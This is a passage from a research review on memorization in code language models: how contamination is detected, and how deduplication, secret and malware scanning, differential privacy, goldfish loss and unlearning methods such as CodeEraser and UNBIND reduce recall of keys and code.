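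Comparing a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff can also miss contamination. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a model reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on problems from after their cutoffs in the original wording, but showed no clear drop with the new wording.

The researchers then took 40 scientific papers that were certainly in the training data of OLMo 2 7B and estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The right paper ranked first 77.5% of the time when the question was a passage from the paper with words left out, but 17.5% of the time when the question was newly written about the same paper. A model may therefore have trained on the source of a question even if this can't be detected from its score.

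A task's date also doesn't matter if the model finds the answer during the test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that an agent may find a solution on the web or in files left in the test environment. They argue that testers have to isolate every run and read the record of what the agent did.

### Changing a known task

Testers can also alter a task that a model may have seen. They can disguise the code around the problem, so that the model is less likely to recognise it, or change what the program has to do, so that a memorised answer is wrong.

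In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from popular Python projects in which a model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. They reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, but left the bug itself unchanged.

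All four models succeeded less often. The success rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 44.6% to 36.2% for GPT-5.1, and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It fell from 56.7% to 42.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but the researchers tested that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. They tested each change separately on three of the models. Renaming lowered the success rate most, and rewording the description lowered it little or not at all.

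Disguising code might lower a model's success rate simply by making the code harder to understand. To check this, the researchers disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model's success rate stayed at 17.27%. But that is only 19 solved tasks. On the older benchmark, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same proportional drop here would be four or five tasks, which random variation could easily hide.

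The drop also doesn't show that the models had memorized the fixes. A programmer who knows Django, a popular web framework, would also be slower if someone renamed all its parts. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised code, but submitted the same fix both times. Familiarity with the code saved the agent a lot of searching, but the agent didn't need it to solve the problem. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) found that models performed well on security exercises after renaming and added code, but less well after heavier combinations of changes.

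Changing the correct answer is a more direct test. A task that asks for the largest number in a list, for instance, might become one that asks for the second largest. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, made such variants of two benchmarks and measured how much of its original success rate a model lost:

relative loss = 1 − (success on changed tasks / success on original tasks)

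The average loss was 11.8% on MBPP+, a set of simple Python tasks, and 45.9% on the harder BigCodeBench. Rewording the tasks without changing the answer caused no loss on MBPP+ and a 5.4% loss on BigCodeBench, so the wording explains little of the average loss.

The researchers multiply this loss by the similarity between the model's answers to the changed tasks and the original solutions. The product is high only if the model fails often and its code stays close to the original solutions. They count similar code that still works as ordinary reuse.

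The researchers acknowledge that even a high product does not prove that the original task was in the training data. When they fine-tuned models on some of the tasks, the product rose on tasks they had held back. The models couldn't have memorized those tasks during fine-tuning, so they had probably become more rigid in general.

The one test of this kind on published security fixes is in *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026), which made small changes to the input of eight open code models and measured the largest resulting drop in performance. StarCoder's drop was as high as 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems included in its training data. On CVEFixes, a collection of known vulnerabilities, the drop was below 0.1 for all eight models.

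A low score suggests little memorization of the collection, but a model that performs badly from the start would also score low because its performance can't drop much. A high score is also ambiguous, since it can reflect a gap in the model's knowledge.

### Searching for the output

The most direct evidence of recall is a match between a model's code and an existing program. If the training data is private, testers compare the output with the public original.

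In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, both because of such matches and because the benchmark's tests were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5, which had the reference solutions, questioned three other models about the tasks. For each strong case, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

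All three models reproduced fixes or task descriptions for some tasks. GPT-5.2 was given a hint and produced the exact fix for a Django bug that occurred when the username was missing. The fix also checks for a missing password, which the hint did not mention, so that detail probably came from memory. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines that a fix had removed and the programmer's comment. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a two-line fix from only the task's ID number.

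These are selected examples, and OpenAI does not report how often the models succeeded. Chen and colleagues measured a rate for the models in their own study by revealing each task description piece by piece and having human experts judge whether the model supplied details it had not yet received. Every model recalled specific code from the fix or details of its tests on more than 18% of tasks. The rate of complete verbatim recall is probably lower, because a model can recall a detail without reciting the whole fix.

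A model can solve some of the benchmark's problems without recalling a memorized fix. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 fixes by an earlier system, which found that the problem description already contained the complete solution in about a third of cases. The system could have copied those fixes from the prompt.

The fixes in SWE-bench are often only a few lines long. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, tested whole programs. They gave 13 models written specifications for 186 projects based on public GitHub repositories. Each model started with an empty folder and no internet access, and solved a task only if its program passed every hidden test. To measure copying, the researchers split the model's code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and counted how many also occurred in the original:

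overlap = matching 12-token runs / all 12-token runs in the model's code

The table shows seven of the models. The success rates are averages over four runs, and the overlap figures come from one run.

| Model | Tasks solved | Highest overlap | Tasks above 50% overlap | Tasks above 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
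| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.7% | 30.5% | 0 | 0 |

An overlap of 98% across a whole project is very unlikely without memorization. Moderate overlaps are harder to interpret, because programs that do the same job share standard code. The researchers did not test projects newer than the models' training data, which would have shown how much overlap to expect by chance. Overlap is also measured as a share of the model's code, not of the original, so a short program made of copied pieces can score high even if most of the original is missing. The models usually wrote much less code than the original projects contained.

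Copying did not reliably help the models solve tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved tasks with more than 50% overlap less often than the other tasks, by 0.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 solved them more often, by 9.6 and 5.3 points. The two groups of tasks may also differ in difficulty.

OpenAI, by contrast, found evidence that models do better on SWE-bench problems they have seen in training. Differences in the instructions may explain the different results. Some SWE-bench tests require details that the problem description leaves out, such as the name of a new option, and a model that recalls them from training can supply them. Ding and colleagues tried to state everything their tests would check, so recall would help less.

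A search for matching text finds copies but misses most adaptations. If a model rewrites every line of a remembered program but keeps its method, or translates the program into another language, the search may find no long match. GPT-5.6 Sol's low overlap therefore rules out extensive copying, but it doesn't show that every solution was new.

None of these projects was malware, and there is little evidence of models reciting malware. But some current models can reproduce long stretches of public software, so a model may be able to recite a malicious program even if it is long.

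### Does recall add to the harm?

Recall is arguably a minor problem because attackers have easier options. They can usually find a published exploit with a web search, and capable models can write their own. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents running on 2025 models found 34 previously unreported vulnerabilities, so the agents could not have memorized exploits for them from published reports.

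Models have improved quickly since then. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists results on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications. The best result in March 2025 was 12.5%, while GPT-5.3-Codex reached 90% in February 2026. Some of the increase may come from scoring errors, which later versions of the benchmark corrected, or from training on public descriptions of the flaws.

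The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested models on security exercises in February 2026. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), the best models solved nearly all the medium-to-hard exercises and a substantial share of the hardest, which imitate real attacks.

A recalled exploit is code that already worked for someone, so using it may take less skill than directing a model to write a new one, and it can save a lot of work. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports, and much longer without a working example. A model running on the attacker's own computer also needs no internet connection and may retain code that websites have since removed.

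These advantages are real but probably small for the strongest models. A recited program may contain errors, and the flaw it exploits may have been fixed years ago. An agent that can write exploits can also test and repair them. Recall matters more for a model that can recite an exploit but couldn't write one. Such models tend to be small, but small models usually memorize less. No published experiment appears to have compared attackers using recalled code with attackers using newly written code, so the size of the difference is unknown.

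Stopping a model from reciting malicious programs verbatim is at best a partial protection, because a capable model can still write an equivalent program. Reducing that risk requires limiting what the model will help with, whether or not the code already exists.

A model can't reinvent a random key, so blocking verbatim output prevents the model from doing harm with it. Anyone who finds the key elsewhere can still use it until the owner revokes it.

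## How far do cleaning the data and changing the training prevent recall?

Developers try to remove hazardous strings before training by deleting repeated text and scanning for secrets and malware. Both steps reduce recall, but neither reliably removes a key that occurs in many different files. Changing the training procedure can also help, but the change with the strongest guarantee against recall makes models much less capable, and its guarantee fails for strings with many copies.

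### How deduplication works

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, developed two complementary methods. The first finds exact repeats. Software joins all the documents into one long sequence and sorts all its endings alphabetically. An ending is the text from any position to the end of the sequence. For the word "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Endings that begin with the same text are next to each other, so a single pass through the list finds every repeated passage. If a passage of at least 50 tokens occurs in two documents, the software deletes it from one of them.

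The second method finds documents that are nearly the same. It splits each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and compares the sets of runs:

similarity = runs in both documents / runs in either document

Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the software first computes a short numerical fingerprint of each document and selects pairs whose fingerprints partly agree. With Lee and colleagues' settings, this step selects a pair with a similarity of 0.8 about 99.5% of the time, a pair at 0.7 about 30% of the time, and a pair at 0.5 almost never. A slower comparison then confirms or rejects each selected pair.

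Lee and colleagues tested near-duplicate removal and exact-duplicate removal on C4, a collection of 360 million web documents in which one 61-word sentence occurred 61,036 times. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original and cleaned versions, then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. Passages of 50 or more tokens copied from the training data made up 1.926% of the output when the model was trained on the original data, 0.189% after near-duplicate removal, and 0.138% after exact-duplicate removal. Training on the cleaned data did not make the models worse at predicting new text.

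Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found a possible reason for such a large effect. On average, models produced a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy. Removing nine of the ten copies should therefore reduce recall by far more than nine tenths. They also compared two of Lee and colleagues' models, and the one trained on deduplicated data emitted about a twentieth as much training text as the other.

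Carlini and colleagues tested the same models with prompts from the training data and found a smaller benefit. Exact deduplication reduced the memorized share from 3.6% to 1.2% for sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, but it didn't help for sequences with more than about 100 copies. They suspect that the software missed slightly different copies of these sequences.

These three results come from one set of models, so they don't confirm each other independently. Deduplication had a smaller effect in another family, Pythia. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the deduplicated versions memorized only slightly less than the originals, possibly because they trained on the smaller dataset one and a half times, which brought back some of the repetition that deduplication had removed.

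### Copies that survive

Altered copies also help a model memorize a passage. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) planted 100-token passages and altered copies of them in the training data of four small models. A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced contributed 60% to 65% as much to memorization as an exact copy. A copy with half its tokens replaced still contributed 13% to 19% as much.

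Shilov and colleagues then examined SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had already removed nearly half of the original data as near-duplicate documents, but more than 700,000 sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times each. The researchers took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies and estimated that each also had about 4,000 copies with at most 14 edits. Deleting exact repeats of 50 tokens would remove many of these, but an average of 2,500 copies with up to 20 edits would remain per sequence. These figures are for unusually common sequences, and the researchers extrapolated them from 5% of the dataset. Surviving near-copies could explain why a model retrained without exact copies of 1,000 memorized sequences still completed most of them.

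Exact copies of a key survive deduplication because they are short and the text around them varies. *StarCoder* treated two code files as near-duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.7. Suppose two unrelated files have 1,000 five-token runs each and share only a 20-token key. They share 16 of 1,984 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.008. Comparing whole files would therefore keep both, along with thousands of other files with the same key.

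Searching for exact repeated passages can miss keys, because most keys are shorter than the usual minimum of 50 tokens. The search catches these short keys only when the surrounding code is repeated too, for example when people paste a whole snippet. A lower minimum would catch more keys but also delete common phrases and standard lines of code.

An experiment by Shilov and colleagues suggests that these short copies contribute to memorization. The researchers cut altered copies of a passage into 20-token pieces and scattered them through the training data. The pieces still contributed about 48% as much to memorization as exact copies of the whole passage. A key that occurs in many unrelated files resembles such a piece, though the researchers did not test keys.

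Developers also apply deduplication unevenly. StarCoder's developers had no time to deduplicate commits. Each commit in their data contains the code before and after a change, so an unchanged key near the edited lines appears twice. The recipe in *GneissWeb* (2025) deduplicates each portion of the data separately, keeping the first copy of each repeated passage, so one copy can survive in every portion.

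StarCoder's developers also limited JSON and YAML files, which mostly store data and settings, to one gigabyte per format. They wanted the model to learn the formats without using compute to memorize the contents, and the limit could also reduce recall of secrets.

### Scanning for secrets

A scanner can remove any key it recognises, however short the key is and however many copies exist. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early model from BigCode, the open project that later built StarCoder. For that early model, the project used detect-secrets, a free tool that looks for known key formats and for strings that look random. For StarCoder, it trained its own detector, StarPII, a small language model that also uses the surrounding code.

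| Detector | Test set | Share of real secrets found | Share of flagged strings that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| detect-secrets | 34 keys (SantaCoder) | just over 50% | almost 80% |
| detect-secrets | 118 keys (StarCoder) | 49.15% | 3.62% |
| StarPII | 118 keys (StarCoder) | 80.81% | 62.38% |
| StarPII | 148 passwords (StarCoder) | 95.96% | 70.94% |

Ben Allal and colleagues found that detect-secrets sometimes flagged file paths, web addresses and hashes, which look as random as keys. They added filters to prevent this, but stricter filtering also made the tool miss more real keys. They left passwords for later work. Passwords are hard for this kind of tool to detect because many are ordinary words with no fixed format.

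On the larger StarCoder test, detect-secrets raised about 27 false alarms for every real key it found. Many of the false alarms were in languages such as Go and C#, which the earlier evaluation had barely covered. False alarms damage the training data because the software replaces harmless code with a marker.

StarPII's developers paid 1,399 people to label personal data and secrets in 12,000 files, but the files contained only 308 keys. A first version trained on these labels found 53% of the test keys. The developers then had other models label another 18,000 files and trained on those before the human-labeled ones, which raised the share to 81%. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) gives StarPII a score of 90% overall but only 70% for keys.

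Even these rates may be too favourable. The developers chose 7,100 of the 12,000 files with the help of detect-secrets and similar pattern searches, so the test probably has too few keys of the kinds that such tools miss. The human labels were also incomplete. In 300 files that the developers checked, the workers had marked 91% of the keys.

A detector that misses one key in five can leave many copies of a common key in the data. If StarPII missed copies at random, a key in 1,000 files would remain in about 190 of them. But copies of the same key look alike, so the detector may remove nearly all copies of one key and hardly any of another.

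*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* reports using StarPII again without changes. Nie and colleagues still obtained 311 secrets that they verified as real from the 15-billion-weight version of StarCoder2, so StarPII almost certainly missed at least one copy of each. This count doesn't give StarPII's miss rate, because the number of secrets it removed is unknown.

Newer pipelines add more checks. *CIDR* (2026), which introduces a dataset of industrial source code, describes a pipeline that uses five detectors and scans each repository again after redaction. The pipeline withholds any repository in which it still finds a secret. The second scan can catch failed redactions, but not secrets that the detectors don't recognise.

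CIDR detects keys with gitleaks, another free pattern-based scanner. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on software that records what AI agents do, lists the kinds of secrets that a set of gitleaks rules misses, including private-key files, some login tokens, passwords, database connection strings and several cloud companies' keys. These gaps are serious because private keys alone are a large share of real leaked secrets.

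### Scanning for malware

Malware scans are harder to judge because code dataset developers have not published miss rates. The number of files that ClamAV flagged in StarCoder2's data doesn't show how many malicious files it missed.

Public code contains a lot of readable malware. *SourceFinder* (2020) identified 7,504 GitHub repositories with malware source code, using a method that was right about 89% of the time. That count isn't directly comparable to ClamAV's, because one repository can hold many files and StarCoder2's data came from a different selection of repositories. Running ClamAV on a collection like SourceFinder's would give a rough estimate of how often it misses malware source code.

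### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one unit of training data can affect the trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single unit. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Adding one unit can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small extra probability δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. To achieve this, the software calculates how each training example would change the weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then combines the changes and adds random noise, which hides the effect of any single example.

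*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with one billion weights, trained this way from the start. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10^-10. If a random key occurs in only one such sequence, a model trained without that sequence would have practically no chance of producing the key, so the first term on the right is close to zero. The probability that VaultGemma reveals the key is then at most about δ, or one in nine billion, for any realistic number of attempts.

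The guarantee is much weaker for copied keys, because it counts every sequence separately, even if two are identical. For a key in k sequences, the standard calculation replaces δ with

δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With VaultGemma's values, the limit is about 0.8% for ten sequences and 46% for twelve. At thirteen it exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules out memorization, although the model does not necessarily memorize the key. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, so a single document containing a key could account for seven of those thirteen copies without anyone having copied the key. Differential privacy therefore works best with deduplication and scanning.

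Google also tested recall directly by prompting VaultGemma with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking the next 50. The model reproduced none of them, even allowing for differences of up to 10%, so the true rate is probably below three in a million. However, memorization was already rare without this training method. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports a rate below 0.1% for the ordinary model trained on the same data mixture. The test also did not focus on keys or on text with many copies.

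Training with differential privacy makes models much less capable. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size, answered 39.8%. Google says VaultGemma is roughly as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

A model that can't learn a key from one document also has trouble learning a rare fact. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that a fact had to recur several times before a model trained with differential privacy learned it. They fine-tuned an older model on Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI that were newer than its original training data, and had it write about the same topics. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential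 privacy at ε = 8, the share was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning. The differentially private models often made up false claims instead of leaving out facts they had failed to learn.

### Skipping tokens during training

The "goldfish loss" is a change to training that takes less compute. It leaves some of a text's tokens out of the loss, so the model still receives them as context but does not learn to predict them. When the model later generates the passage, it has to guess those tokens, and a wrong guess can make the rest differ from the original.

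The software decides whether to skip a token based on the tokens just before it, so it skips the same places in every copy of a passage. If it skipped tokens at random, the model would eventually learn every token of a repeated passage from one copy or another.

*Apertus* (2025) reports training a family of open models with the goldfish loss for the whole of pretraining, with 2% of tokens skipped. In test models with 1 to 8 billion weights, this kept verbatim recall low without making them worse at other tasks. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) measured the effect on book passages, using a score that is 1 when the model's continuation matches the original. After 128 exposures, an ordinary model with 8 billion weights scored above 0.95 on most passages, while models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4.

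The goldfish loss also works on much larger models. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), researchers continued training models with 70 and 405 billion weights on Wikipedia pages. With this loss, exact matches fell to about the level for pages not used in this training. Recall in the larger model still rose slightly, probably because it had already memorized the skipped tokens during its original training.

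*A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) tested versions that skipped a quarter or a third of tokens, and found that skipping more reduced recall further but made the model worse. The results for fine-tuning are weaker. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), the average memorization rate was 6.05% with the goldfish loss, compared with 8.29% when the researchers only stopped training early. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that the goldfish loss worked better when combined with LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights, especially when the data contained duplicates.

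These tests mostly used long passages of ordinary text, and the method probably protects keys less well. If the software skips 2% of tokens at random, there is about a two-in-three chance that it skips none of the tokens in a 20-token key. Copying a key into different files can also weaken the protection, because Apertus's software decides whether to skip each token based on the 50 tokens before it. Different tokens can therefore be skipped when the same key follows different code, and the model can learn from one file what it missed in another.

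### Removing a whole subject

Developers can also remove every document about a dangerous subject, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out knowledge relevant to biological threats before training, then trying to restore it with further training. The filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens of this further training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download, since users can retrain them.

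The aim here is to prevent a capability rather than the recall of particular strings. Filtering out the whole subject might stop a model from writing new malware, but much of the knowledge behind malware is ordinary programming or material that defenders need. The biology results therefore don't show that a similar filter would work for malicious code. Even if it did work, a model could still use instructions in its prompt.

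Subject filters don't work against leaked keys, which can appear in code for any purpose. A few missed documents may teach a model little about a large subject, but a scanner that removes 99% of leaked keys can still leave hundreds of copies of a working key.

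## Can a memorized string be removed or blocked after training?

Developers can make a trained model much less likely to output a chosen string, but published tests have not shown that current methods erase the string from the model's weights. Output filters can block exact copies of known strings but miss many altered copies. Cancelling a leaked key is the most reliable remedy, because the key is then useless even if the model outputs it.

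### Unlearning by gradient ascent

The surest way to remove a string is to delete every copy from the training data and train a new model. This is usually too expensive for a large model, and it does not always work. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a phone number, which a retrained model could still generate because it has learned from other numbers what a phone number looks like. This problem doesn't apply to long random keys, which no model can guess.

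Unlearning methods instead change the weights of the existing model. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse. For a text x of N tokens, the ordinary training loss is

L(x) = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

where p₁ is the probability the model gives to the correct first token, p₂ the probability it gives to the correct second token, and so on. Training lowers this loss. Gradient ascent raises it, so each step makes the text less probable.

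The loss can rise without limit, and the weights that store one text also help to produce others, so raising the loss for too long makes the model lose other abilities. A common safeguard is to penalise the new model for differing from a copy of the original on chosen texts that it should still handle in the same way. The penalty added to the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same token probabilities and grows as they differ.

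Both versions treat the whole file as text to forget, including the harmless code around a key. Chu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scrub It Out!*, introduced CodeEraser, which raises the loss only on the sensitive segment and continues ordinary training on the code around it. Its loss function is

loss = −L(s) + γ × L(c) + λ × [α × KL(r) − KL(s)]

Here s is the sensitive segment, c is the surrounding code and r is other code that the model should retain. Training minimizes the total, which falls when the sensitive segment becomes less probable, when the surrounding code becomes more probable, and when the model stays close to the original on the retained code. The last term lowers the total further as the model's predictions on the sensitive segment move away from the original ones. The other symbols set the balance between these aims, and the researchers used γ = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and α = 1.

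### What CodeEraser achieved

Chu and colleagues tested CodeEraser on five code models, 32 samples at a time. They measured memorization with four scores. For the simplest, they gave the model the correct text up to each point and counted how often its first choice for the next token was right. For the other three, they let the model continue the text on its own and counted how many runs of three, five or ten tokens also occurred in the real continuation. They tested the models' other abilities with HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

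On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model from Alibaba, CodeEraser cut the four scores by 93.89% on average. The share of correct next tokens fell from 96.26% to 8.49%. The process took about 25 minutes on four GPUs.

| Model | Coding performance kept, gradient ascent | Coding performance kept, gradient ascent with constraint | Coding performance kept, CodeEraser | Cut in memorization scores, CodeEraser |
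|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot-small | 64.08% | 74.77% | 102.10% | 90.82% |
| CodeParrot | 55.38% | 50.11% | 88.96% | 92.01% |
| CodeGen-350M-Mono | 87.76% | 79.25% | 96.78% | 82.96% |
| CodeGen-2B-Mono | 89.23% | 86.98% | 94.82% | 86.11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.44% | 85.83% | 99.99% | 93.89% |

Qwen kept 99.00% of its coding performance according to the study's introduction, but 99.99% going by the scores in its results table. The apparent gain for CodeParrot-small means little because that model solved fewer than 5% of the problems to begin with.

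CodeEraser preserved more coding performance than the other two methods on every model, so restricting the reversal to the secret seems to limit the damage. It is less clear whether the method would work on a large scale. CodeParrot's coding performance held up when the researchers erased up to 128 samples together, but declined noticeably at 256 and 512. They left larger sets, such as 10,000 samples, to future work.

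The samples contained e-mail addresses, IP addresses and keys, and the main results do not separate them. In a smaller test on CodeParrot, erasing only API keys and server login keys improved the model's coding. Chu and colleagues suggest that such keys are unusual strings that distract a model from more useful patterns.

### What counts as forgotten

Chu and colleagues count a group of samples as forgotten once its average scores fall below the averages for files the model was not trained on. For CodeParrot and CodeGen, these files were in languages missing from the models' training data, such as Ruby and Rust. For Qwen, they were Python programming problems that its developers had excluded from training.

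Ordinary code is a poor control for a secret because any code model can predict its many brackets and keywords. A model that was not trained on a random key should get almost none of the key's tokens right. To pass, a model had to score below a threshold of 41% to 54% of next tokens correct, depending on the model, so it could retain a large part of a key and still pass. CodeGen-350M-Mono passed with 45.13% of the tokens correct, below its threshold of 48.79%. Qwen's 8.49% is much more convincing evidence of forgetting.

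The group average can also hide a failure. If the model still predicted every token of one key in a group of 32, that key would add only about three percentage points to the average. The scores also come from the same samples the researchers used for unlearning, so they don't show whether the model would still recall a key when different code precedes it, and a key can occur in thousands of files. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate the choice of texts to forget instead of taking it for granted.

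The study used the same thresholds to estimate that about 7% of training samples show sensitive memorization. The researchers scanned 5.3 million Python files with detect-secrets, which flagged 939,665, and tested the shorter flagged files on CodeParrot-small and CodeGen-350M-Mono. In CodeParrot-small, the flagged text scored above the threshold in 376,740 samples, or 7% of the whole dataset. The figure for the CodeGen model was nearly the same.

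That estimate is probably much too high as a measure of memorized secrets. Many e-mail addresses end in a common domain, which a model can predict without having memorized the address. Unfamiliar programming languages are also harder to predict than Python, which lowers the threshold for counting a sample as memorized. In StarCoder's evaluation, only about 4% of the strings that detect-secrets flagged as keys were real. A sample could also count as memorized with only about half its sensitive tokens correct, so the estimate isn't limited to verbatim recall.

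These objections apply less to the samples that Chu and colleagues chose for unlearning, where the models typically predicted at least 90% of the sensitive tokens. But CodeEraser relies on detect-secrets to find the segments it should erase, so it cannot target secrets that the tool misses. In StarCoder's evaluation, detect-secrets missed about half of the real keys.

A comparison with new random keys in the same format would be a better test of whether the model still favours the old one.

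### Whole programs

CodeEraser did much worse in a test with longer targets. In *UNBIND*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a set of Python code and then tried to make it forget 300 of the examples. They scored the overlap between the model's output and the originals from 0 to 1. CodeEraser reduced the score from 0.4847 to 0.3872, which is about a quarter of the gap to the 0.0907 scored by a model fine-tuned without the 300 examples.

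The comparison puts CodeEraser at a disadvantage, because its developers designed it for short secrets inside a file. Shan and colleagues were also testing it against their own method. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, a 2025 benchmark, also suggests that length matters, rating entire copyrighted files as the hardest of its three tasks to forget because they are the longest. A malicious program is also long, so CodeEraser's results on short segments give little reason to expect that it could make a model forget one.

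Shan and colleagues' method, UNBIND, leaves the model's weights unchanged and works on its hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. A detector compares each state with those typical of the target code. If they are similar enough, UNBIND shifts the state to make the target's next token less likely.

UNBIND reduced the overlap score to 0.0042, and the model solved 76 of 164 programming problems, compared with 78 before. The researchers also repeatedly tried to extract the code, and the number of examples from which they recovered an exact run of at least 50 tokens fell from 201 to none.

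This suppresses the code effectively, but it does not imitate a model never trained on the code, which reproduced far more of it by chance or from its earlier training. The protection also lasts only while the added software is running, and someone who downloads the model could leave that software out. *K-Bench* (2026) likewise says that such methods in general may suppress the output but leave the stored information intact.

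### Does unlearning remove information or hide it?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal a precise meaning. Let Y be the fact to remove, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning has removed the fact if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the fact is a random key. If the training data had contained a different key, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. By this definition, pushing a key's probability far below that of keys the model never saw is not removal either, because the weights still depend on the key.

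Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tested for it indirectly. They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to forget a set of facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. The facts reveal little about one another, so retraining on some should not have restored the rest if the model had truly lost them.

The model mostly regained the knowledge. For facts learned in its original training, its accuracy after this retraining was at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. This held for three unlearning methods, including a version of gradient ascent with continued training on other text. Guessing accounts for part of the 88%, since the questions were multiple choice, but the recovery was close enough to complete to show that the methods had mainly hidden the facts rather than removed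 them.

Deeb and Roger also tried raising the loss only on the tokens that contained the fact, such as the year in a sentence about a historical event. This made no significant difference compared with using the whole sentence. Restricting unlearning to the sensitive tokens, as CodeEraser does, may therefore protect other abilities without making the removal any more thorough.

The outcome differed for random birth years that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. After two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not much better than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. This fits the Gemini Nano experiment, in which further fine-tuning on harmless code removed planted keys. Tests on planted strings may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for strings from the original training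 data.

Facts that do not come back after this retraining may still be hidden in the weights. Answering the test's multiple-choice questions about history is also very different from recalling a random key token by token. Nobody appears to have run this test on keys that a model memorized in its original training.

### Repeated attempts

A forgotten answer can also come back without retraining. Most unlearning studies check only the model's single most probable output, but *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) sampled up to 128 answers to each question. It tested small models that had learned fictional author biographies and then unlearned some of them. The table shows the average chance that at least one answer revealed the forgotten fact.

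| Model | One answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained data | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO, a variant of gradient ascent | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a later version of NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| Trained without the biographies | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| RULE, the researchers' own method | 0.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. In their control, a model that had never seen the biographies produced 62.2% of the facts in 128 attempts, so many of the answers must have been easy to guess. Only the excess over that figure is evidence of memory. There is an excess of about 21 percentage points for gradient ascent and 12 for NPO, but none for BLUR-NPO.

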